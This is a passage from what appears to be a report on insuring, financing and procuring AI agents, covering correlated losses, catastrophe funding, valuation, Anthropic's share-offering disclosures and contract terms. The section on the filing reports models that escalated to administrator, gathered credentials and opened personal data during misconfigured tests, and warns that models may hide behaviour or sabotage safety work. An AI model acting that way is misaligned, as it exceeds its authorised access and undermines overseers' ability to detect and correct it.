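The other reason is that many customers may claim at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a $1 million limit, and each customer has a 1% annual chance of a loss that uses up the whole limit. The insurer expects ten claims a year. If claims are independent, there is less than a 0.2% chance of more than 20, so $20 million will nearly always be enough to pay them.

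Suppose 400 of those customers use the same model and an update makes all 400 agents fail. The insurer owes $400 million. To pay them all from $20 million, it would have had to limit each policy to $50,000.

Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a fault in one provider's model could plausibly cause losses for many customers at once. Those losses won't necessarily be the same, because some customers will be using an older version and others will have agents that can only read documents. If a faulty model had started deleting data, firms with narrowly scoped access tokens and separate backups would have had much smaller claims than PocketOS.

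Reinsurance offers only limited protection. An insurer with too many customers on one model can pass some of the risk to a reinsurer, but the reinsurer may be taking the same risk from 50 other insurers. An insurance tower, in which several insurers each cover part of a large company's risk, has a similar weakness. If the ten insurers in one tower also share the towers of 200 other companies that use the same model, all ten will face claims at once when that model fails.

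A single policyholder can also have thousands of losses from one mistake. Harbor points out that an agent may repeat an error until somebody notices. The policy therefore needs a rule for when several losses count as one event. If an agent gives 3,000 customers a wrong quote that costs the firm $200 each, the total loss is $600,000. With a $5,000 deductible per event, the insurer pays $595,000 if the losses count as one event and nothing if they count as 3,000 separate events.

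The same rule can work against the firm. Suppose an agent causes ten losses of $800,000, and the policy pays up to $1 million per event and $5 million a year. Ignoring the deductible, the insurer owes $1 million if the losses count as one event and $5 million if they count as ten. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify what makes several losses count as one, such as a shared model version, instruction or attacker.

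They also recommend that insurers exclude shared risks they cannot yet insure, such as failures at a model provider. Insurers could then more easily offer higher limits for other risks. But the exclusion needs careful wording, because almost any mistake by an agent comes partly from its model. Excluding all losses arising from the model could remove most of the cover. Excluding only provider outages and defects in a particular release would be narrower, though investigators would still have to determine whether an accident came from a defect or an ordinary error.

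### More policies do not remove a shared risk

Insurers normally make their results more predictable by selling more policies, because when one customer has an unlucky year, most others do not. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* shows why this stops working when customers share a cause of loss.

The paper supposes that each year has a probability q of a systemic event, such as a faulty model update. In an ordinary year, losses are independent and average m₀ per policy. In a year with the event, they average m₁. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches:

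q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²

The formula doesn't include the number of policies. Selling more policies averages out the luck of individual customers, but not the effect of a good or bad year, which all customers share.

Suppose the event has a 2% chance of happening each year, and the average loss per customer is $2,000 in an ordinary year and $100,000 in a year when it happens. The variance of that average is 0.02 × 0.98 × $98,000², so its standard deviation is $13,720, while the expected loss is only $3,960. For the table, assume also that individual customers' losses have a standard deviation of $20,000 around the average for the year.

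| Policies | Standard deviation of average loss, no shared cause | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | $13,865 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $13,721 |
| 1,000,000 | $20 | $13,720 |

An insurer with 10,000 of these policies might charge $6,000 a year for each and collect $60 million. In an ordinary year it pays $20 million in claims and keeps $40 million before expenses. In a bad year it pays $1 billion, $940 million more than it collects. If it started with no other capital, it would need 24 ordinary years in a row to save that much, and there is a 38% chance that a bad year comes first. The insurer could therefore go bankrupt even though its premiums more than cover its average losses.

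Spreading customers across model providers helps somewhat. If a third of the policies depend on each of three providers, and each provider has an independent 2% chance of a bad year, the standard deviation falls from $13,720 to about $7,900. The insurer would have trouble reducing it much further because there are few large providers. Shared losses would also be smaller but more frequent, since the chance that at least one provider has a bad year is nearly 6%. And the providers may not be independent, because an attack that works on one company's model sometimes works on another's.

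Reducing the losses in a bad year stabilizes an insurer's results more than making bad years less frequent by the same proportion. Halving the annual chance of a bad year, q, from 2% to 1% cuts the standard deviation of annual losses by about 29%, while halving the gap between losses in bad and ordinary years cuts it by 50%. A safeguard that limits the damage from a faulty model may therefore be worth more to an insurer than its effect on everyday accidents would suggest.

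The numbers for a real portfolio are far less certain, because nobody has enough experience of systemic AI failures to know whether q is 2% or 0.2%. The formula also assumes that every policy faces the same event. Its main conclusion at either value of q is that if a shared event is possible and would affect losses, an insurer cannot remove the risk just by selling more policies.

### How a standard changes shared losses

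A common standard can reduce losses in a bad year by limiting what each agent can do. Suppose a standard requires spending caps and separate backups, which reduce the average loss in a bad year from $100,000 to $30,000. If the model is just as likely to fail and the other figures are unchanged, the standard deviation falls from $13,720 to $3,920. Requiring updates to be introduced gradually would also help, because firms that had not yet installed a faulty version could wait.

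But a standard can also expose many firms to the same failure. Many firms might meet a requirement to filter hostile text by buying the same filter, and an attacker who found a way past it could then attack them all. Shared security software can fail even without an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Suppose each firm in a group loses an average of $2,000 a year, and the losses are independent. A new standard halves these ordinary losses to $1,000, but it leads all the firms to use the same filter, which has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would bring every firm's loss for that year to $60,000. Each firm's expected loss falls to $1,590. But an insurer with 10,000 of these customers, which used to pay about $20 million every year, would now pay about $10 million in most years and $600 million in a year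 when the filter failed. It might have to raise its premiums to pay for the extra capital, even though expected losses had fallen by a fifth.

Shared tests can have a similar effect. AIUC currently runs the quarterly tests itself, so agents from many companies could pass with the same weakness if the tests miss it. Using several testers and changing the scenarios would reduce this risk but make results harder to compare.

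Standards can avoid some of the risk of losses that hit many customers at once by specifying an outcome instead of a product. For example, a rule that no agent may delete live data without separate approval lets firms enforce it in different ways. Insurers can check whether firms do so by recording which model, filter and cloud host each customer uses. If 70% of certified customers use the same filter, the discount for certification should be smaller than their individual test results would justify. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to support a shared research body on systemic AI risk, as American car insurers do for road safety.

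### Paying for the largest losses

Ordinary policy limits and reinsurance are far too small to cover some possible AI disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They note that the loss of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. They propose three main sources of money to pay for AI catastrophes.

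A **mutual insurer** would belong to the developers it insured. If six developers each paid in $1 billion and promised another $1 billion after a disaster, the mutual would have up to $12 billion. Its members understand the technology, and each would have a reason to insist that the others take care. But they are also competitors, so they may not want to show one another their safety problems. The second payment is less certain than the first, because a disaster that led governments to restrict advanced AI could leave all six developers short of money when that payment came due. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also warns that it may take a legal requirement to get developers to join.

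An insurer might sell investors $2 billion of **catastrophe bonds** and put the proceeds in a trust. If no disaster happens before the bonds mature, the investors get their money back with interest. If one does, the insurer uses the money to pay claims. Because the money is already in the trust, the insurer doesn't have to worry about whether the investors can pay.

The bond's terms have to define a disaster precisely. An outage of more than 48 hours at a named provider would be easy to verify, but that definition would miss a faulty model that never went offline, which could also bring the insurer huge claims. A definition based on the insurer's actual losses would fit those claims better, although investors might wait years for the lawsuits to finish. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, but an AI disaster could also bring down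 the shares of the largest technology companies, so investors would probably demand a higher return.

A **government backstop** would pay for losses above what private insurers could bear. If the mutual paid $12 billion and the bonds paid $2 billion, a $100 billion disaster would leave $86 billion for the government or the victims to cover. A government can borrow far more than insurers can and spread the cost over many years. It could also keep insurance available after the first disaster, which may matter as much as paying the first claims.

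A free government backstop would subsidise dangerous development. If the $100 billion disaster had a one-in-500 chance of happening each year, the backstop would cost taxpayers an expected $172 million a year. The government could charge developers for this cover and offer it only to those that met a safety standard. But the standard would have to measure catastrophic risk, so a certificate showing that a support agent rarely invents refund policies would be almost irrelevant. Charging safer developers less would be harder still, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check the risk estimates against.

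All three arrangements pay compensation after a disaster but do less to encourage prevention. An insurer can lose no more than it owns. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion in assets covers a developer whose model has a one-in-1,000 annual chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the insurer's own expected loss is $10 million. Even if the insurer estimated the probability perfectly, a premium based on its own losses would reflect only a thousandth of the expected harm.

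Human extinction cannot be insured. Insurance moves money from people who escaped a loss to people who suffered it, and after extinction there would be neither. Nobody would file a claim, so an insurer could promise any payout without setting aside money, and the policy's price would not reflect the danger. Governments could still tax or forbid the activity that creates the risk, but they would have to estimate the danger without a market price.

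## How investors and lenders use standards

A loss that insurance doesn't cover falls first on a company's shareholders, who own only what is left after it has paid everyone else. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of their books, some of the money was to come from its own funds, according to a Financial Times report cited by Semafor. That was a copyright case, but an uninsured loss from an AI agent would fall on shareholders in the same way. If the loss left the company unable to pay its debts, lenders would lose money too.

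### What each investor can lose, see and demand

| | Can lose | Can see | Can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder in a listed company | The money paid for the shares | Public filings and news | Little alone, beyond one vote per share in most companies |
| Venture investor | The stake in a young private company | Private documents, and often the product itself | A board seat, or changes before the next round of funding |
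| Lender | The loan and unpaid interest | Private accounts and any reports the contract requires | Higher interest, security, or conditions on how the borrower operates |
| Credit rating agency | Its reputation and future fees | Public filings and often confidential information | Nothing directly, but it can lower the rating |

A lender gets back at most the loan and interest, so it cares mainly about failures large enough to prevent repayment. A venture investor can lose the whole stake but may make 50 times that amount if the company succeeds. Shareholders in listed companies can sell their shares within seconds, so each has less reason to spend money investigating.

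Venture investors and lenders can use standards most directly, because they can ask for evidence before they invest or lend. An investor doing due diligence on an agent developer with an AIUC-1 certificate could ask which agent the certificate covers, what the latest quarterly tests found, and how many tasks the agent performed and how many incidents it had in the past year. The investor would also want to know which customer losses the developer has promised to cover. Ordinary shareholders have to rely on what the company publishes, which rarely includes safety test results.

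### From an agent's failures to a valuation

Suppose an agent developer expects to earn $20 million a year indefinitely, before any losses from agent failures. Investors who require a 10% annual return would value it at $200 million ($20 million ÷ 0.10). If the developer has a 5% chance each year of an uninsured $40 million loss, its expected profit falls by $2 million a year and its value falls to $180 million.

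Investors could instead raise the discount rate, the return they require. At 12%, a company earning $20 million a year is worth about $167 million. If they also deduct the expected loss, the value falls to $150 million, and they may have counted the same risk twice. Textbook finance deducts the average loss from the cash flow and raises the discount rate only for risks that investors cannot spread across many companies. A fund that owns 500 companies can diversify away the risk of a deleted database at one of them, but not the risk that a model used by half of them fails.

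If meeting a standard halves the annual chance of the loss and costs $400,000 a year, the developer's expected profit rises from $18 million to $18.6 million. Discounted at 10%, that raises the company's value from $180 million to $186 million. An investor who regards the certificate as paperwork counts only its cost and values the company at $176 million. The developer therefore has a reason to skip certification unless investors believe it predicts losses.

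Suppose a lender makes the developer a one-year, $50 million loan and would recover 60% of it after a default. Ordinary business trouble creates a 1% chance of default, and agent failures add two percentage points. Agent failures therefore raise the expected loss from $200,000 to $600,000, and the lender needs to charge about 0.8 percentage points more interest to cover the increase.

The lender could also write a covenant, a condition the borrower must meet for the life of the loan. The covenant might require separate backups, insurance and a current certificate. If these requirements cut the extra chance of default from two percentage points to half a point, the expected loss falls to $300,000 and the lender could charge 0.6 points less.

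Lenders can often demand early repayment if a borrower breaks a covenant. This gives borrowers a strong incentive to keep a required certificate current, but a healthy company could default if its certificate lapses because an auditor is late. Giving the borrower 60 days to renew would avoid this. Most loan contracts are private, so it is hard to know how many lenders already set conditions for AI agents.

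### What companies tell their investors

The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in the risk sections of their annual reports, up from 12% in 2023. Investors can learn from this that companies' lawyers consider AI important, but a sentence such as "our AI may produce inaccurate results" applies equally to careful and careless deployers.

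In December 2025 the Investor Advisory Committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, recommended more specific disclosure about AI. Companies would define the term, describe how their boards oversee AI, and report its material effects on their operations and on consumers. The committee can only advise, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was wary of writing detailed rules for each new technology. Even if the SEC adopted the recommendation, companies could still define AI differently from one another and would not have to publish their agents' failure rates.

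Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, also published a paper in 2023 asking boards to take responsibility for AI, explain how their companies use it and manage its risks. It reportedly planned to support a 2024 shareholder proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed with 37.5% of the vote, as did a similar one at Netflix with about 43%, though votes of that size often persuade managers to talk to their critics. Both proposals asked for reports and principles, which are much easier to supply than test results.

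The SEC can punish companies for false claims about AI. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders, most of which still needed human help. In April it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers were making by hand.

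These cases concern companies that made exaggerated claims about their AI. They make it riskier to invent a low failure rate but give companies little reason to publish the actual one. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main antifraud rule, though they can sue over misleading half-truths.

A company also takes a legal risk if it tells investors that something might happen when it already has. Unisys, a technology services company, paid $4 million in 2024 after the SEC found that it had called cybersecurity risks hypothetical even though it knew of two intrusions. The same reasoning could apply to a deployer that warns investors its agent "could" delete data, if the agent has already done so and the loss was material.

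### Anthropic's securities filing

The law is stricter when a company first sells shares to the public, because buyers can sue if the registration statement omits a material fact it should contain. Anthropic published its statement, called an S-1, on 26 October 2026. Its risk section is almost 70,000 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

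Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Mills reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

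Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the four incidents happened. One outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in July. It found the fourth in August among transcripts the first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

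An investor who read the July announcement would therefore have counted too few incidents, even though the company was trying to find them all. The later search is reassuring about the transcripts it covered. But a model tested without its usual cyber safeguards operates under very different conditions from a customer's agent, so neither search gives investors a failure rate for the products that earn Anthropic's revenue.

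Anthropic also warned that it may become worse at measuring whether its models behave as intended, because the models are getting better at hiding what they are doing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a related concern that a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect it, since Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research. Good test results may therefore become less informative to investors as models improve.

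Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also reports uncapped indemnities and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when investors or others sue a company's leaders. The higher costs may mean that insurers see more danger, but insurers also tend to charge more when a company goes public, because it gains thousands of shareholders who could sue.

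Anthropic also presents safety measures as a business risk. It may delay, restrict or cancel a model if tests show a problem, and it warned that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so losing a tenth of one quarter's revenue to a delay would cost more than the copyright settlement.

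Lenders would look closely at Anthropic's promises to pay for computing power, which Mills puts at $750 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments even if customers leave, and missing certain obligations could put Anthropic in default on other agreements and force it to repay debts early. An agent failure that drove away customers could therefore do far more financial damage than the first lawsuit. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow in the first half of the year.

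Mills thinks the document is unusually candid. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both can be right, because Anthropic mentions the possibility of human extinction, which almost no other company has done, but only briefly, and it treats most problems with its models as ordinary.

Anthropic's public shareholders have little power to require independent tests of its agents. According to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so the founders could defeat a proposal for such tests even if every other shareholder supported it. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board, and Anthropic must by law balance profit against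 its public mission and the interests of the people it affects.

This structure also protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to spend less on safety. Whether that makes its models safer depends on how the founders and the trust use their power. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is the right body to hold this power and points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

### Disclosed risks and priced risks

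A risk is priced if investors would pay more for the same company without it. Disclosure alone is weak evidence that a risk is priced. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies going public commonly list many risks. One reason is that a warning helps them defend against later lawsuits.

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 and offered 980 million of them. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this was above the range the company had given investors and valued it at $1.5 trillion. The price doesn't show whether investors ignored the warnings, because they could have been more optimistic about profits and deducted a large amount for the danger. For example, if they believed that Anthropic had a 10% chance of becoming worthless through an accident,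 they would have valued it at about $1.67 trillion without that risk.

Some analysts had tried to price particular risks in advance. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, expected a risk premium to lower the offering price unless Anthropic presented a credible plan to use several vendors after 2029. It gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance and expected the filing to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, depending partly on the founders' control and the status of the trust. Disclosure can therefore change an investor's assessment. These assessments concerned suppliers and voting rights, which are easier to assess from a contract than an agent's failure rate.

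The risk of human extinction probably has almost no effect on Anthropic's share price, for much the same reason that nobody can insure against it. Extinction would make every other investment worthless too, so selling the shares would not protect anyone.

Researchers often use event studies to look for priced risks, comparing a share's movement after some news with the movement expected from the rest of the market. They can't use this method on Anthropic's four incidents, because the company announced them before its shares began trading on 19 November. The later price falls are also hard to interpret. The shares fell 8.5% on 20 November during a wider retreat from AI companies, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*. They fell another 13% four days later, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off*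 (2026) reports no clear cause.

The second fall removed roughly $200 billion from Anthropic's value. An agent failure that cost $1.5 billion would reduce the company's value by only 0.1%. If the shares typically move 4% a day for unrelated reasons, researchers would need to average about 6,000 such incidents to distinguish the effect from chance. Share prices are therefore a poor way to detect ordinary agent losses at the largest model providers, although a $1.5 billion loss would be obvious in a small developer's share price.

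Larger movements in share prices can have several explanations. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. Investors may have been worried about unreliable answers, but Microsoft had also just launched a rival product, and they may have decided that Google was falling behind.

Cyberattacks provide better evidence because there have been many more of them. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya et al., 2021) found that when attackers took customers' financial information, shareholders lost much more than the direct costs of the attack. That suggests investors would also react if an agent leaked such data, but it is weaker evidence that they would pay more beforehand for a company whose agent was less likely to leak it.

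### Lessons from environmental and social ratings

Investors who want a simple measure of safety might turn to a rating, as they already can for companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. Each ESG rating agency chooses its own measures. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these agencies and found that the correlations between pairs of ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's is about 0.99.

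The paper also attributed 56% of the disagreement to differences in how agencies measured the same topic. One agency might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, for example, while another counts lawsuits. Differences in which topics the agencies included accounted for 38%, and differences in the weights they gave each topic accounted for 6%.

Ratings of AI agents could diverge in the same way. One agency might rate security by the share of planted instructions that an agent resists, another by whether the company has a security policy, and a third by the number of incidents the company has reported. The third measure would reward companies that don't look for incidents. The seven areas of disclosure that Tomei and colleagues propose would help investors agree on which topics to cover, but the ESG results suggest that agreeing on the test matters more. An agreed test would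 specify the attacks, the agent's permissions and what counts as a failure.

Conflicting ratings weaken a developer's incentive to improve. If a developer spends $1 million on better access controls and one agency raises the developer's score while another lowers it, investors have little reason to pay more for the shares. The developer may also advertise whichever rating is highest.

Credit rating agencies agree partly because they try to predict the same visible event, a failure to repay. But they can agree and still be wrong, as they were about many American mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. If rating agencies all relied on one test of AI agents, they could all be wrong in the same way.

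Credit rating agencies can already account for agent failures without a separate AI score. Standard & Poor's, for instance, starts with a company's business and finances, then adjusts for factors such as its available cash and the quality of its management. An agent failure could affect any of these, and a certificate might be modest evidence of good management. Agencies may still react late. Moody's lowered its outlook for the credit bureau Equifax to negative in May 2019, citing the costs of a data breach disclosed 20 months earlier.

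### Whether investors will reward safety

The most hopeful argument is that investors who own a little of almost everything should want developers to use safeguards, because these investors share in the losses at other companies. Suppose a developer can save $100 million by leaving out a safeguard, but this would cause an expected $400 million of losses at other listed companies and $300 million of harm to the public. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company would gain $1 million from the saving and lose an expected $4 million on its other holdings. A founder whose only investment is 20% of the developer would gain $20 million by leaving out the safeguard.

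Norges Bank Investment Management is in a similar position to that fund, since it owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. But neither investor's calculation includes the $300 million of harm to the public. The fund would also pay the whole cost of investigating the developer, while every other diversified owner would share the benefit. Its 1% of the votes may have little effect if the founders hold a majority.

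Venture investors often have the opposite incentive. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for a tenth of a start-up that could launch its agent carefully or quickly. A careful launch has a 20% chance of making the company worth $500 million. A quick launch has a 25% chance, because it beats competitors to the market, but also a 5% chance of an accident that causes $1 billion of harm to other people. In every other case the company ends up worthless.

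The investor's stake is worth an expected $10 million with the careful launch and $12.5 million with the quick one. Once the expected harm of $50 million is included, the quick launch is worse for society by $25 million. The prospect of a lawsuit against the start-up after an accident would not change the investor's choice, because the company would have almost nothing left and the investor cannot lose more than the original $10 million.

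Even an investor who cared nothing about the harm would choose the careful launch if the careless agent were harder to sell. If customers refused to buy without a certificate that only the careful version could get, the quick launch might have a 10% chance of success instead of 25%. The investor's stake would then be worth $5 million with a quick launch and $10 million with a careful one.

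## How buyers use standards in procurement

A buyer that requires a certificate excludes suppliers without one, whatever their price, whereas an insurer that trusts the certificate charges holders less. Suppose a furniture retailer wants an agent that answers customers and issues refunds. Supplier A has an AIUC-1 certificate and charges $300,000 a year. Supplier B has no certificate and charges $220,000, but the retailer expects B's agent to cause $60,000 more in losses than A's. Including those extra losses, B is still cheaper, at $280,000 compared with $300,000 for A, but it cannot bid if the retailer requires the certificate.

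The requirement gives B a much stronger incentive than a discount on its insurance would. If B earns a 20% margin, each lost contract costs it $44,000 a year in profit, so a $100,000 certificate would pay for itself within a year if it won B three contracts. But a requirement is cruder than a price, because it gives A no reason to become safer once it has passed and shuts out a safe supplier that never applied for a certificate. The retailer pays $20,000 more than it had to. It might still prefer the rule, because its $60,000 estimate could be badly wrong and asking for a certificate is cheaper than having engineers examine every bidder.

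### One purchase, from questionnaire to audit

The retailer first sends A a security questionnaire. Most of the questions are about data, such as who can read it and where A stores it. For an agent, the retailer should also ask which tools it can use, who sets the refund limit, and whether A will give notice before changing the model. Because A writes its own answers, the retailer attaches them to the contract so that a false answer is a breach.

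The retailer then checks that the certificate covers the version of the agent that can issue refunds. It also asks for A's latest test results and runs its own trial, replaying 2,000 old conversations. The agent gets six refunds wrong. At that rate, it would make 1,200 mistakes a year in 400,000 conversations, costing $48,000 at $40 each. Six errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the true annual cost could plausibly be anywhere from $18,000 to $104,000.

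The retailer and A then agree on warranties, which are promises about the product. Software suppliers commonly promise that a service will work much as its documentation describes, but disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of AI answers. The retailer persuades A to also promise to keep its certificate current, give 30 days' notice of a new model, and keep wrong refunds below 0.5% of conversations. If A misses the refund target, the retailer gets $2,500 (10%) off that month's fee. This is little compensation, since wrong refunds would cost the retailer about $13,300 a month at an error rate of 1%.

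A's indemnity covers third-party claims over copyright and over data breaches that A causes. A generally caps its liability at one year's fees, but the cap is $1.5 million for a data breach, and copyright claims have no cap.

An indemnity from a start-up with little money is worth only as much as the start-up's insurance, so the retailer requires A to carry $5 million of cover. The retailer also needs to read the policy's exclusions, because a one-page certificate of insurance may not show that the policy excludes generative AI. If $5 million is the most the insurer will pay in a year, A's customers have to share it. A fault that hit 200 of them equally would leave $25,000 for each.

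Finally, the retailer gets the right to audit A once a year and after any serious incident. Large suppliers often resist this and offer an outside auditor's report instead. The retailer should at least insist on the traces of its own customers' conversations. The audit right does not cover the model provider, because the retailer has no contract with it.

Under these terms, the two companies would split some possible losses as follows:

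| Loss | Total | Supplier pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of wrong refunds, at 0.3% of conversations | $48,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| Copyright claim over the agent's answers | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Data breach that the supplier caused | $2.4 million | $1.5 million | $900,000 |
| Injury after the agent gave bad assembly advice | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Agent offline for a week during a sale | $150,000 | $2,500 | $147,500 |

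The contract moves the copyright claim and most of the losses from the breach to A. The retailer keeps the losses most specific to agents, those from wrong actions and wrong answers, and must rely on its own insurance for them. The injured customer can still sue the retailer.

Making A pay for every loss would not necessarily make the agent safer. Only A can stop the agent from inventing policies, but the retailer decides whether the agent may refund $50 or $5,000 without approval. If A paid for every wrong refund, the retailer would have little reason to choose the lower limit.

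### How SOC 2 became a condition of sale

No general law requires American software companies to get a SOC 2 report, but many business customers will not buy without one. For the report, an accountant checks a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

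The report spread partly because it saves work for both buyers and suppliers. If 60 customers each sent a supplier a questionnaire that took 20 hours to answer, the supplier would spend 1,200 hours answering them. One report can replace many of those answers. As more suppliers get a report, buyers can demand one without losing many bidders, and a supplier without one begins to look suspicious. A start-up may then pay for the examination because one large customer has asked for it, even if the start-up thinks its security is already good.

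An agent standard could spread in the same way, and the joint certification from AICPA and AIUC gives it a head start because buyers already ask for SOC 2. But SOC 2 has no overall pass mark. The accountant gives an opinion and lists the controls that failed, and a purchasing department that only checks whether a report was received will never read that list. Suppliers then compete to have a report, and a careful examination helps them no more than a quick one.

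A clean SOC 2 report would also be weak evidence of how the retailer's agent behaves, because A's staff could all log in securely while the agent kept promising refunds the retailer does not offer.

### What governments require

American federal agencies buy AI under memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. M-25-22, from April 2025, tells agencies to protect government data, avoid dependence on one supplier and favour American AI. Its companion, M-25-21, requires testing before use, continued monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a benefit. Agencies must use their contracts to get the evidence they need for this from suppliers. In December 2025, M-26-04 added that language models must be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

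The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has been turning such policies into contract language. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to AI in general. In June, GSA issued a narrower version covering data in large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected, with complaints about the neutrality principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

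GSA issued the clause around the start of October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). An agent built on a language model could easily handle the kind of data the June draft covered, but protecting that data would not necessarily limit what the agent can delete or spend.

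European public buyers can use voluntary model contract clauses that a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The full version, for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and submit to audits. A lighter version covers other systems. Both leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a city using them would still need to settle there who pays when its agent fails.

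| Rule | Force | Written for |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office memoranda | Bind federal agencies | AI systems and language models |
| GSA clause | Binds suppliers whose contracts include it | Data in language models, in the June draft |
| CMMC | Binds defence suppliers whose contracts include it | Suppliers' own computer networks |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary | AI systems, in a high-risk and a light version |

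None of these rules is written specifically for agents, and none is known to require an agent standard such as AIUC-1. For now, a company that gets an agent certificate to help it sell has to rely mostly on private buyers to value the certificate.

### The Pentagon's nine-year certificate

The third rule in the table, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), is the best precedent for requiring a certificate for government contracts. It covers how contractors protect government information on their own networks, so a firm could pass even if its AI agent deletes databases. Tomei and colleagues nevertheless present it as an existing technical safety standard for AI. Congress has since told the defence department to write security requirements for the AI it buys and to build on schemes such as CMMC, so CMMC and the AI requirements may converge.

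Defence contractors handling sensitive information have had to follow a list of 110 security requirements from NIST since the end of 2017. At first the US Department of Defense mostly accepted contractors' own word that they complied, and its inspector general then found some that had not. The department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme added checks. Firms with only basic contract information assess themselves, many with more sensitive information need an outside assessor every three years, and government assessors examine firms doing the most sensitive work. A senior official at each firm has to affirm compliance every year, and a false statement can lead to a fraud case.

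The department announced the scheme in 2019 and simplified it in 2021. It began putting the requirement in contracts on 10 November 2025, and outside certification was due to become a regular condition a year later. The scheme is due to be in full use in November 2028, nine years after the announcement. The 110 requirements come from a version that NIST published in 2020, which contractors still have to meet even though NIST replaced it in 2024.

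That delay is tolerable for rules about passwords and encryption but would be much worse for agents, because AIUC-1 would go through 36 quarterly releases in nine years. A buyer could instead require "the current release", but suppliers would then be promising to meet requirements that nobody has written yet. A compromise is to name a release and give suppliers six months to move to each new one.

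### Requirements that only large suppliers can afford

The defence department estimated that outside certification at the middle level of CMMC would cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years, and a larger firm about $118,000. Averaged over the three years, the annual cost is 3.5% of defence sales for a small firm that sells $1 million a year, and less than 0.01% for a large one that sells $500 million. The estimates leave out the cost of the safeguards themselves, because the department reasoned that contractors should already have had them. Tomei and colleagues accept that such costs keep new firms out and can reduce competition.

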